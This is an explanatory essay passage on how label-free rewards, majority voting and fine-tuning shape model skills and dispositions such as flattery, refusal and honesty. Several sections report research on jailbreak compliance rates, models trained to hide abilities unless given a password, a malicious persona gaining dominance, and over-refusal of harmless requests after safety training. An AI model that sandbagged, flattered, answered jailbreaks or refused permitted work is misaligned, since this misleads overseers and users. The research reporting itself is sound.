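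The proof of convergence assumes that the initial leader always wins, but another option can win a vote with few responses. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions with ten options, and counted a question as decided when one option reached 95%. Chance matters most at the start. If two options are close, a few lucky votes can put the second ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30% of the time. When the researchers kept training on 1,792 decided questions, no other option ever overtook the winner.

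They could also predict before training which answers would win. Their simulation used only the starting probabilities and measurements of how raising one option's probability affects the others, and it did better than a statistical model fitted to the actual results. Sharing parameters across 64 questions trained together reduced how often the initial leader won from 83% to 68%. All the answers were single letters and the training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so longer responses could behave differently.

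Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error in majority voting. A sample may fail to reflect the model's most common answer, and that answer may itself be wrong. Taking more samples shrinks the first risk exponentially but doesn't reduce the second. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a vote of three picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, a vote of 11 does so 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 does so 98% of the time. Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether a large majority is correct.

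### What a vote would do to a behaviour

The derivation applies to any behaviour that a program can sort into categories and count, such as refusing a request, agreeing with a user or praising a plan. For a common behaviour, the prediction depends on how often the behaviour occurs in each kind of conversation, and an overall rate can hide those differences.

Suppose a model flatters users 30% of the time. If the rate is 30% in every conversation, frank answers win every vote. With β = 0.5, flattery falls to about 5% after one round and below 1% after two. But the model might flatter 90% of the time in a third of conversations, perhaps those about creative writing, and hardly ever in the rest. Flattery then wins the vote in that third and rises to more than 98% there. The overall rate rises to about 33%, and the model becomes more predictable within each kind of conversation.

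That calculation treats each conversation separately, but training on one conversation is more likely to affect others when it rewards a disposition than when it rewards a mathematical error. Flattering a poet and flattering an entrepreneur probably draw on some of the same parameters, while two wrong sums may have nothing in common. If so, Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that the pushes towards flattery would add up across prompts. Ding's model suggests that one response could come to dominate in every conversation, especially if neither response is clearly more likely in many of them. A model that flatters only poets could end up flattering everyone or no one, depending on which response gains an early advantage.

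Majority-vote rewards can improve reasoning when the model's confidence tracks correctness. For a disposition, the similar condition is that the model's most common response is the one its developers want, but the vote provides no information about whether it is. When two responses are nearly tied, training could strengthen either one, so repeated runs from the same starting model could settle on opposite dispositions.

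## What counts as latent, for a skill and for a value

Rewards based on coin tosses or majority votes add no outside information about which answers are right, so any improvement they produce must come from the model and its prompts. Several 2026 experiments suggest that training with rewards based on an answer key, which does add such information, can give a model skills it lacked, though the strength of that evidence depends on what counts as lacking a skill.

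### The capability boundary

Zhai, Shao and colleagues offer a definition in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it can solve at least once if it has unlimited attempts:

B = {problems for which pass@k stays above zero as k → ∞}.

Training expands capability if the trained model's set includes a problem that the original model's set does not. Zhai and colleagues also limit how many times a model can use a tool in each attempt. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model has to search for the director's name and then for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts don't help.

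Taken literally, the definition includes nearly every problem. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so any answer short enough to write has some chance of appearing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of samples, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. In practice, researchers choose a limit, such as 64 or 128 attempts. If a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 4.7% for 64 attempts and 2.3% for 128. A problem that a model solves 2% of the time would look unsolvable in 27% of tests with 64 attempts.

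Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, build the limit into the concept. They define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creation changes the set. They distinguish four regimes:

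| Regime | Before training, the behaviour is | What makes it common |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | already frequent | Examples or preferences that favour it |
| Tail reweighting | rare, but visible in many samples | A reward that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | at the end of a chain of unlikely steps | Search, tools or credit for partial progress |
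| Unsupported | effectively absent | New information, such as a stronger model's solutions |

Tail reweighting is easy to mistake for creation because it can produce very large gains. Suppose behaviour a is 1,000 times rarer than behaviour b. Li and Liu use a more general form of the odds formula for majority voting:

ln(q_a/q_b) = ln(p_a/p_b) + (R_a − R_b)/β,

where p and q are again the probabilities before and after training, β is the penalty for leaving the starting model and R is the reward. If a earns 1 and b earns 0, then a overtakes b once β falls below about 0.145. At β = 0.1, a ends up 22 times as common as b. A user would see a completely different model, although training only reweighted what was there.

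### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds skills

In 2025 the best evidence favoured elicitation. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend what a model could solve.

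In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), researchers identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's guidance on them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The teacher supplied the new reasoning, so the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings and with the example of the film quotation, which Qwen3-8B could learn from rewards only after fine-tuning had introduced it.

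Results on agents, which are models that use tools over several steps, challenge the elicitation view more directly. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that required searching a small set of documents, then tested it on 100 new questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. On a single attempt, the trained model had a success rate of 33.5%, against 36.3% for the original. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 questions and the original solved 77. The trained model therefore gained on the original as attempts increased, which is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found.

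But the difference is small. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and if training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is clearer. A copy of the model that learned from expert demonstrations on the same 200 questions solved only 73. Nine questions were solvable only by the model trained with rewards and one only by the model trained on demonstrations, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning reweighted the original model's search strategies and added few new ones. In Li and Liu's terms, that is closer to tail reweighting than to discovery.

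Databricks reports a larger effect in *KARL* (2026), which describes search agents built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on biomedical questions, the better of two answers from the trained agent scored higher on average than the best of 16 from the original. The researchers trained a second agent to identify people and things from scattered clues. It solved, at least some of the time, 37.2% of the questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, although the researchers had left these questions out of training. But 16 failures are weak evidence that the original model couldn't solve a question. A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails 16 times in a row in 44% of cases, so the original model would probably have solved some of these questions with more attempts.

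*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model could acquire a skill without practising it. The researchers invented four systems of symbolic calculation, including one based on cipher-machine rotors and another on knitting instructions. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that chained two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. The average success rate on these was 60%, a rise too large for sampling error to explain.

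Their explanation is that modest improvements in steps the model could already do compound over a chain. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes the chain 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70%, it completes the chain 17% of the time, so a nearly impossible task becomes feasible. Whether this counts as creating a skill depends on how many attempts the model is allowed before training. At 0.24%, it would most likely fail all of 128 attempts, but would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

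*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites two other results, which suggest different answers to whether post-training can teach new skills. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles and found that the models seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. The findings are compatible if post-training can teach new skills, but much less easily than it brings out old ones. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think it is very poorly understood how much of post-training is only elicitation.

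Elicitation explains much, but not all, of how training improves skills. Rewarding correct answers can enable a model to solve tasks it had failed in more than a hundred attempts, mainly by making its existing abilities reliable enough to combine.

### Why these tests fail for values

In mathematics, agreement among answers is some evidence that they are correct, because different sound methods lead to the same number, while mistakes can lead to almost any number. When a user asks whether to tell a friend a painful truth, no answer is favored in this way, and a 70% vote for tact would look as convincing as a 70% vote for honesty.

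The capability boundary fails for a different reason. A model can easily produce both a behaviour and its opposite, whereas it usually can't be both able and unable to solve the same problem. If a base model deceives in 2% of its replies to a certain request, 256 samples would almost certainly include both honest and deceptive replies, so both honesty and deception would count as latent under pass@256.

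Prompting makes the problem worse. If a value counts as latent whenever a prompt can elicit it, then almost any value that people have written about is latent, and the claim that training "surfaces" values can hardly be false. For example, Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David decides to protect his own ambitions and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. With another opening, it could presumably have written a David who tells her the truth and withdraws.

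As with flattery, it matters how often a value governs ordinary behaviour and whether it still does when the situation changes. Keeping a promise in a story is weaker evidence of a value than keeping one to a user when breaking it would be easier. Consistency also matters. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions during a task and has a 90% chance of acting honestly in each. If the decisions are independent, it stays honest throughout only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per decision, that rises to 61%. As with Wang and colleagues' chains of operations, training could strengthen a disposition that was already common and so produce an agent that stays honest through a long task, which the original agent almost never did.

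An agent's decisions are unlikely to be independent of each other, though. A model that predicts text well keeps characters consistent, so a character who lies at the start of a story is more likely to lie later. An agent may therefore be mostly honest or mostly dishonest within a task, depending on which character it has begun to enact. In that case, 90% honesty could mean that one task in ten goes badly wrong from beginning to end, and training would have to make the dishonest character appear less often.

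### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues make the choice of character the basis of a general account. Their persona selection model has two central claims:

1. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems.
2. Post-training refines the model's version of one character, the Assistant, and users of an AI assistant mainly interact with that character.

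In this account, a base model is somewhat like an author, who has to understand every character's motives without sharing them. An Assistant can exist before any post-training. If the text begins with conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers, a base model will often continue in the same way, because that is the most likely continuation. Post-training makes this character the default and changes its traits.

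Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the example's response to its prompt. Training on the response should make the Assistant more like that character, including in ways the example doesn't show. Suppose developers train a model to claim that it doesn't know the contents of its hidden instructions. A character who made this claim would be lying, so the training may make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. Training it to say that it can't share the instructions should not have this effect.

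Two motives that lead to the same answers earn the same reward, as with the model that praised a weak business plan. But if the model has learned from human writing that people who flatter in business usually want something, rewarding flattery could strengthen that motive too. The motive would be latent in the sense that the association came from pretraining and the reward only activated it.

Under the persona selection model, post-training "refines" the Assistant as well as selecting it, so it could give the character a combination of traits that no one in the pretraining text had. Marks and colleagues mention traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with having no lasting memory or with being switched off. They also leave open how complete the account is, including whether a model could have goals that belong to no character.

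### Fine-tuning as conditioning

A stricter version of the idea treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in the sense used in probability theory. On this view, a base model that reads a passage implicitly spreads its belief over many hypotheses about who wrote it. Each training example counts as evidence. Hypotheses that made the example likely gain weight and the others lose it, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the examples are independent once the character is known, the rule for comparing two characters is

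odds after training = odds before training × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

where Lᵢ is the probability of example i under the first character divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose the odds of a malicious character against an ordinary helpful one start at 1 to 10,000, and each training example is twice as likely under the malicious character. After 13 examples, the helpful character is still slightly ahead. After 14, the odds have grown by a factor of 16,384, so the malicious character is favoured by about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. After 20, it is favoured by about 105 to 1. A character that a tester would hardly ever see can therefore become dominant after a small amount of consistent evidence. If each example were only 1.1 times as likely under the malicious character, it would need 97 examples to pull ahead.

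Fine-tuning examples often come from one source and resemble each other, so 14 of them may not be 14 independent pieces of evidence about which character wrote them. If the first five make the pattern so obvious that further examples are equally likely under both characters, the factor stops at 32, and the odds remain at about 1 to 312 however many more follow.

The calculation also compares only two characters. A third might be an ordinary assistant with one bad habit, which would produce the same training examples without malice. If this character starts out 1/100 as probable as the helpful one and also makes each example twice as likely, it becomes more probable than the helpful one after seven examples. It stays 100 times as probable as the malicious character, because each example raises the odds of both equally. The training data could distinguish these two only if it included situations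 in which they act differently.

Real training departs from Bayes' rule in other ways. A second pass through the same data changes a neural network again, even though it would give a Bayesian reasoner no new evidence. The size of each update also depends on the learning rate, which has no equivalent in the formula. Fourteen is therefore an illustration of how quickly consistent evidence accumulates, not a prediction about any actual model.

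Marks and colleagues consider the conditioning view somewhat too strong. In one experiment, a user describes a coin toss that will decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to do, and the model predicts the result by completing the user's message. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%. If post-training had only taught the model which character the Assistant is, we wouldn't expect the Assistant's preferences to affect a coin toss in the user's text. Either the training changed the model more broadly, or the Assistant's traits leaked into other parts of its writing.

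### What a random reward can select

On the conditioning view, rewards assigned by coin toss give no evidence about which character the developers want. Kind and cruel answers earn the reward equally often, so each L is 1 and the odds don't change. Li and Liu's equation gives the same result, because when every response has the same expected reward, R_a − R_b is zero and the best policy keeps the original odds between any two behaviours.

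Random rewards still change a model, as the mathematics experiments showed, so different runs could end with different characters. The conditioning view implies only that the direction of change must come from the model's starting tendencies, the prompts or the training algorithm. As an idealization, suppose random updates shift probability between two characters, favouring neither on average, until one takes over completely. A character that starts with 5% of the probability would then take over in 5% of runs. Random rewards would follow the prior in the sense that a common character would usually take over, and a rare one would do so only occasionally, by chance.

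If a rare character took over in most runs, this simple picture would be wrong. The cause might be a bias in the algorithm, like the clipping bias that Shao and colleagues proposed, or an influence from the prompts, but it could not be information in the reward.

### Graded measures of latency

Because nearly every value passes a yes-or-no test of latency, it's more useful to ask how close a value is to governing the model's behaviour. Four measurements on the base model, or on whatever model the training starts from, could help:

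| Measure | What researchers would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting frequency | How often the value decides an ordinary response | Can miss rare behaviour |
| Ease of prompting | How much instruction or how many examples bring it out | Depends on the prompts tried |
| Information needed | How many bits of training data make it reliable | Depends on the training method |
| Internal representation | Whether the network already encodes the trait | Does not show that the trait guides behaviour |

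Starting frequency is the most direct measure of latency, and the most relevant for random and majority-vote rewards. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 samples, its rate is probably below 0.03%. In the example above, a malicious character with odds of 1 to 10,000 would fall below that limit.

Rare characters can be ranked by how easily a prompt brings them out. One might appear after a single neutral sentence, while another needs a page of instructions and disappears as soon as the subject changes. But a failed prompt is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. They report in a summary that fine-tuning worked best, that showing the model a few examples or writing the beginning of its answer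 worked fairly well, and that adjusting its internal activations was not effective. All the abilities were present by design, so a researcher using only a weaker method could have wrongly concluded that some were missing.

The third measure asks how much information training has to add. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this for training on labelled examples. Before each update, they record how many bits the model would need to encode the next correct label, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that label. They add up these costs and subtract what the trained model would need for the same number of new examples:

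excess description length = Σ (cost of each training label before the model learns from it) − n × (average cost of a new label after training).

Suppose five training labels take 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits to encode, and each new label takes 1 bit with the trained model. The excess description length is 11 − 5 = 6 bits, which is the part of the training information that helps with new cases. If the labels are random, the expected excess is zero, because nothing the model learns from them applies to new ones.

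A small amount of information can have a large effect when a model already has the right rule. If the model holds 1,024 rules and an example fits only one of them, that example is enough to identify the rule, even though its label may contain only a few bits. *Bits That Count* (2026) tested the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes a single example was enough. A related measure is the number of parameters that have to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

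These experiments measured skills, and applying the method to values would need some care. A base model also has to learn the format of a conversation, which can use up many of the early bits and make a value the model already had look new. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They also point out that a rule has little effect on the average if it rarely applies. A value that affects 1% of conversations and saves one bit in each improves the average by only 0.01 bits, even if the model had to learn it from nothing. Researchers would have to test a value in situations where it makes a difference, and use the same training method for every value they compare.

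A model's internal representations can show whether training reuses what the network had already learned. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1% of the features (recurring patterns of activity) found in a post-trained model were specific to that model. This suggests extensive reuse, but they warn that reused features may be easier for current methods to find. A representation is also much weaker evidence of a disposition than a high starting frequency, since even an honest assistant has to represent deceit to recognize fraud.

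The four measures can give different results for the same trait. A scheming villain is probably well represented in a base model, easy to prompt and quick to learn from examples, yet rare in ordinary use. Random or majority-vote rewards should seldom make the villain common, but a small set of consistent examples might. By contrast, a base model may almost never seem comfortable with having no lasting memory, and may need long instructions to do so convincingly. Developers might have to supply many examples before that trait held up in new situations. Both traits would count as latent if one successful prompt were enough, but training the second would come much closer to creating something new.

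## Label-free rewards applied to refusals and moral judgements

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal is already common before any label-free training begins. Researchers can count refusals and choose prompts that elicit them, which makes refusal a good disposition for testing the rewards that worked in mathematics. Moral judgement is harder to study because a model can predict what people approve of without acting on it.

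### Majority votes on harmful requests

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran TTRL, the majority-vote method, on five small chat models. They measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with content that a separate safety model classifies as harmful. The requests came from three public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. One collection, Llama Artifacts, contains prompts tuned specifically against Llama-3-8B.

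Training only on competition mathematics hardly changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Across five models and three collections, the rate moved by 6 points or less in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on WildJailbreak, where compliance fell from 35% to 5%. Khattar and colleagues note this drop but don't explain it.

They then mixed about 50 harmful requests into the mathematics questions and tested the models on other requests from the same collection. In separate runs, they mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead and tested the models on JailbreakV-28k. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with before and after training.

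| Model | JailbreakV-28k added | WildJailbreak added | Llama Artifacts added | Ordinary instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 | 27 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 | 1 → 3 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whichever behaviour dominates on the added prompts. This fits well with the 12 cases in which the model refused harmful requests more often than it complied, since compliance fell in 11 of them and stayed at 1% in the other. The three cases in which compliance dominated are a poor fit. Compliance rose from 82% to 94% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, as predicted, but it barely moved in Llama-3-8B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B went from mostly complying to never complying.

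Even the rise to 94% needs some caution, because the reported starting rates differ between comparisons. For the same untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Llama Artifacts, Khattar and colleagues report 76% in the mathematics-only comparison and 82% in this one. For Llama-3.2-1B, they report 0% and 18%.

### What the vote counts

The exceptions probably arise from how TTRL identifies an answer. In mathematics, a program extracts the final number. A refusal has no final number, so Khattar and colleagues' program used the last token of the response. They point out that refusals tend to end alike, often with an apology, while harmful answers end in many different ways.

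Suppose 48 of 64 responses to a request comply, spread evenly over 12 different endings, and the other 16 refuse, all ending with the same word. Each compliant ending gets four votes, while the refusals' shared ending gets 16 and wins. Every refusal earns the reward and every compliant answer earns nothing, although three quarters of the responses complied. The runs also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing in the objective stopped refusals from growing towards 100%.

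This would explain how a model could go from 74% compliance to zero, and it suggests why Llama-3-8B did not. A vote can reward refusal only on requests that the model sometimes refuses, and the prompts selected for Llama Artifacts were ones that this model hardly ever refused. Vote counts for each request would test the explanation directly, since an overall compliance rate doesn't show whether a model answers every request inconsistently or always refuses some and always answers others.

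Two further experiments support the idea that the labels matter. In one, Khattar and colleagues gave no reward when the winning label was not a number. Qwen2.5-0.5B then did not refuse more or lose accuracy in mathematics, so the change in the earlier run came from the votes on harmful requests, not just from exposure to them. In the other, the program gave the same blank label to every response without a number. This rule should favour refusals even more, because refusals seldom contain numbers, whereas instructions often come in numbered steps. It did in some preliminary runs, but not consistently across models and collections.

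Some of the fall in harmful compliance may, however, come from models losing the ability to respond to the question rather than learning to refuse. A model that gives stock answers to everything will rarely write anything harmful. Training on mathematics alone raised Llama-3-8B's score on the AMC from 6.5% to 14.0%, but with Llama Artifacts added it ended at 0%. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 6.2% to 1.2% with WildJailbreak added, often declaring that a question was a classic problem whose answer was 0.

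Ordinary instructions had the opposite effect, raising compliance in all five models by 2 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the votes rewarded following instructions, and that the models then followed harmful ones too. But helpful answers to open-ended instructions also end in many different ways, so by the same reasoning the votes on them should have been weak. Khattar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ordinary instruction tuning made models more harmful. If that happened here, the choice of prompts mattered more than the vote, and random rewards on the same prompts might have had a similar effect.

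### Confidence rewards and a coin-toss control

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, rewarded confidence instead of agreement, so they had no label to extract. They trained four chat models on 15,000 unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset and gave higher rewards to responses with lower token-level entropy. They measured how often each model resisted jailbreaks, averaged over 20 kinds of attack. For two models, they also tried random rewards and a reversed reward that favoured high entropy.

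| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks withstood (%) | Qwen2.5-3B: attacks withstood (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Confidence | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Random | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Reversed | 72.1 | 76.3 |

The random-reward runs are the closest counterpart to the experiments on Qwen2.5-Math. Both models already refused most harmful requests and the prompts repeatedly elicited refusals, so random updates had a common behaviour to strengthen. Refusals still rose by less than a point. A common disposition therefore doesn't always grow under random rewards, even when the prompts elicit it. The evidence is thin, since in mathematics the effect sometimes appeared in only a few runs out of many, and Shen and colleagues used a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. Random rewards also lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 from 66.3% to 60.7%.

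Confidence rewards worked because the models were much more confident in their refusals than in harmful responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, entropy averaged 0.48 per token in safe responses and 1.16 in harmful ones. Shen and colleagues describe this gap as a sign that models know when they should refuse, but they attribute it to safety training, which repeats a limited set of refusals so often that a model can predict their wording with little uncertainty. A stock phrase with no moral content would also have low entropy if training had repeated it as often.

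Late in training, the models also sometimes refused harmless questions. When Shen and colleagues weakened the penalty for diverging from the starting model, the share of attacks the models withstood rose to 99.7%, but their score on a general reasoning test fell by 5.6 points. As with the last-token votes, training favoured uniform responses, and refusals happened to be more uniform than harmful answers.

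### Labelling by coherence

The refusal experiments began with chat models, so the disposition that they strengthened came at least partly from earlier post-training. To learn what pretraining alone provides, researchers have to start from base models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for this called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It takes a collection of unlabelled statements and searches for a set of true/false labels that make sense together. The score of a labelled set D is

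U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions,

where yᵢ is the label of statement xᵢ, P is the probability that the base model gives to that label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second rules out sets that break a simple rule, such as one that calls two different answers to the same sum correct. The search works as follows:

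1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. Choose another statement and give it the label that the model finds more probable after reading the labelled ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, accept the set only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
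5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with claims that one act is more harmless than another. They compare honesty with lying, and writing correct code with cheating on the tests that check it. Each comparison appears in both directions, which makes four claims. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when the labels rate honesty and correct code as more harmless, but 0.3 when they rate honesty and cheating as more harmless. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction. The sum of the logarithms is 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42 for the first set and 4 ln 0.3 = −4.8 for the second, so the first scores higher in the search.

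A Llama model trained on its own ICM labels judged solutions to school arithmetic problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for one trained on the true labels. Nobody supplied the answers during the search, but the model had been pretrained on a great deal of human writing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the pretrained model as a prior and classes the full procedure as semi-supervised. For moral questions, that prior includes the moral judgements in that writing.

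### Moral labels from base models

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They began with 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. One item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice, which the model has to label true or false. With ICM, all four models' labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance and Llama-3.1-70B reached about 75%. The chat versions of the models also scored lower than ICM.

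The second test, ETHICS, covers several kinds of moral reasoning. ICM raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, and from about 58% to 80% on questions of duty and justice. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%. The difference in gains was larger for Mistral-7B, which rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality and from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions.

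The third test pairs 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gives 8,094 combinations. A model fails when it denies a group a right. Base models failed in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9%, and ICM in 4.1%. However, the main version states rights as facts, for example that people from a given country have the right to leave it. For some countries, a well-informed reader might deny this as a matter of law while believing that everyone ought to have the right. All the models failed much less often when the claims used "should have" instead of "have". ICM also selects labels that predict one another, and the expected label for a given right is the same for every group, so ICM has an advantage on this test whatever the model associates with each group.

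Part of the improvement probably comes from learning the task's format. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the tasks that Wen and colleagues had used, such as judging arithmetic solutions and choosing the more helpful of two replies. Showing base models a few examples with random labels was enough to close 53 to 93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. Random labels can't reveal the right answers, but the examples still show the model what kind of answer to give. The prompt format in Wen and colleagues' code also ended in a stray space, which made base models expect a number and may have lowered their scores.

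Shrivastava and colleagues could not fully reproduce ICM either. When they tried it on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They did not use the moral datasets, so the size of the format effect on those datasets is unknown. Even so, comparing ICM with an unprompted base model is a poor way to measure how much moral knowledge the search uncovered.

### Whether a correct label expresses a value

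The Norm Bank, as its creators describe it, records what participants thought. High accuracy on it is therefore good evidence that pretraining gives a model moral knowledge, but not that the model shares the participants' values.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues used ICM to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. It reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. The algorithm brought out a pattern the model had learned, which doesn't show that the model values male authorship. ICM works the same way when the pattern is moral approval.

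ICM would also tend to miss unusual values. Wen and colleagues created a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model did not already associate a poem's quality with the sun, so searching for coherent labels could not reveal the rule. If a base model had an unusual moral outlook, a search for the most predictable labels would probably return the conventional view instead.

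Such methods also don't reliably find the concept that the researchers name. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether political statements were true. Most methods instead separated the statements by political leaning. In another test, the researchers mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, on which they wanted the model to stay uncertain. One method, which repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples, marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Favouring one side where no fact settles the matter looks more like a value than giving a correct Norm Bank label does. But the feedback could have enlarged a slight initial lean, as can happen with the leading answer in a majority vote.

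Fine-tuning on ICM labels can still change a disposition, although only the disposition to judge. People ask chatbots whether something they did was wrong, and a model that reliably answers such questions in a certain way has a disposition to give those judgements. Alizadeh and colleagues also used ICM labels to build a reward model, which they then used to train another model's responses. That model won 71.7% of direct comparisons with one whose reward model had learned from human labels. This tests what a model writes as well as how it labels, but not whether it would keep a promise when breaking it was easier.

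Wen and colleagues used a similar procedure to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They prompted the base model to pick the more helpful, harmless and honest response in each of 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on its labels, and used that reward model to train the assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, and it scored higher on safety. The developers chose which qualities to reward, and the base model applied its own understanding of them.

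### Making conduct match stated rules

A model's description of its own principles may predict its behaviour no better than its moral labels do. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how it handles certain kinds of request, such as those that encourage discrimination. Another model then used Llama's answers to write requests that Llama should refuse according to those answers. Llama refused only 36% of them.

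The researchers then rewarded agreement between the stated rules and the responses. The model itself judged the agreement, taking on several ethical outlooks in turn. Training could change the rules, the responses or both. When only the rules changed, Llama refused 92% of the requests that its new rules implied it should refuse. When only the responses changed, the figure reached 62%. On HarmBench, a separate safety test, training only the responses cut the success rate of attacks from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

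The same kind of reward can therefore move a model's principles towards its conduct or its conduct towards its principles, and the developers have to decide which. The model can also make the two agree by stating a principle so vague that it fits almost any response. In early attempts, it often settled on "be safe". Pres and colleagues prevented this with more specific questions and extra rewards, so the final method relied on more than the model's own consistency. A comparison run in which the judge was given no stated rule did slightly better on the test with newly written requests. Much of the improvement in conduct may therefore have come from the judge's general standard for a good response rather than from the model's stated principles.

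### A tournament of moral arguments

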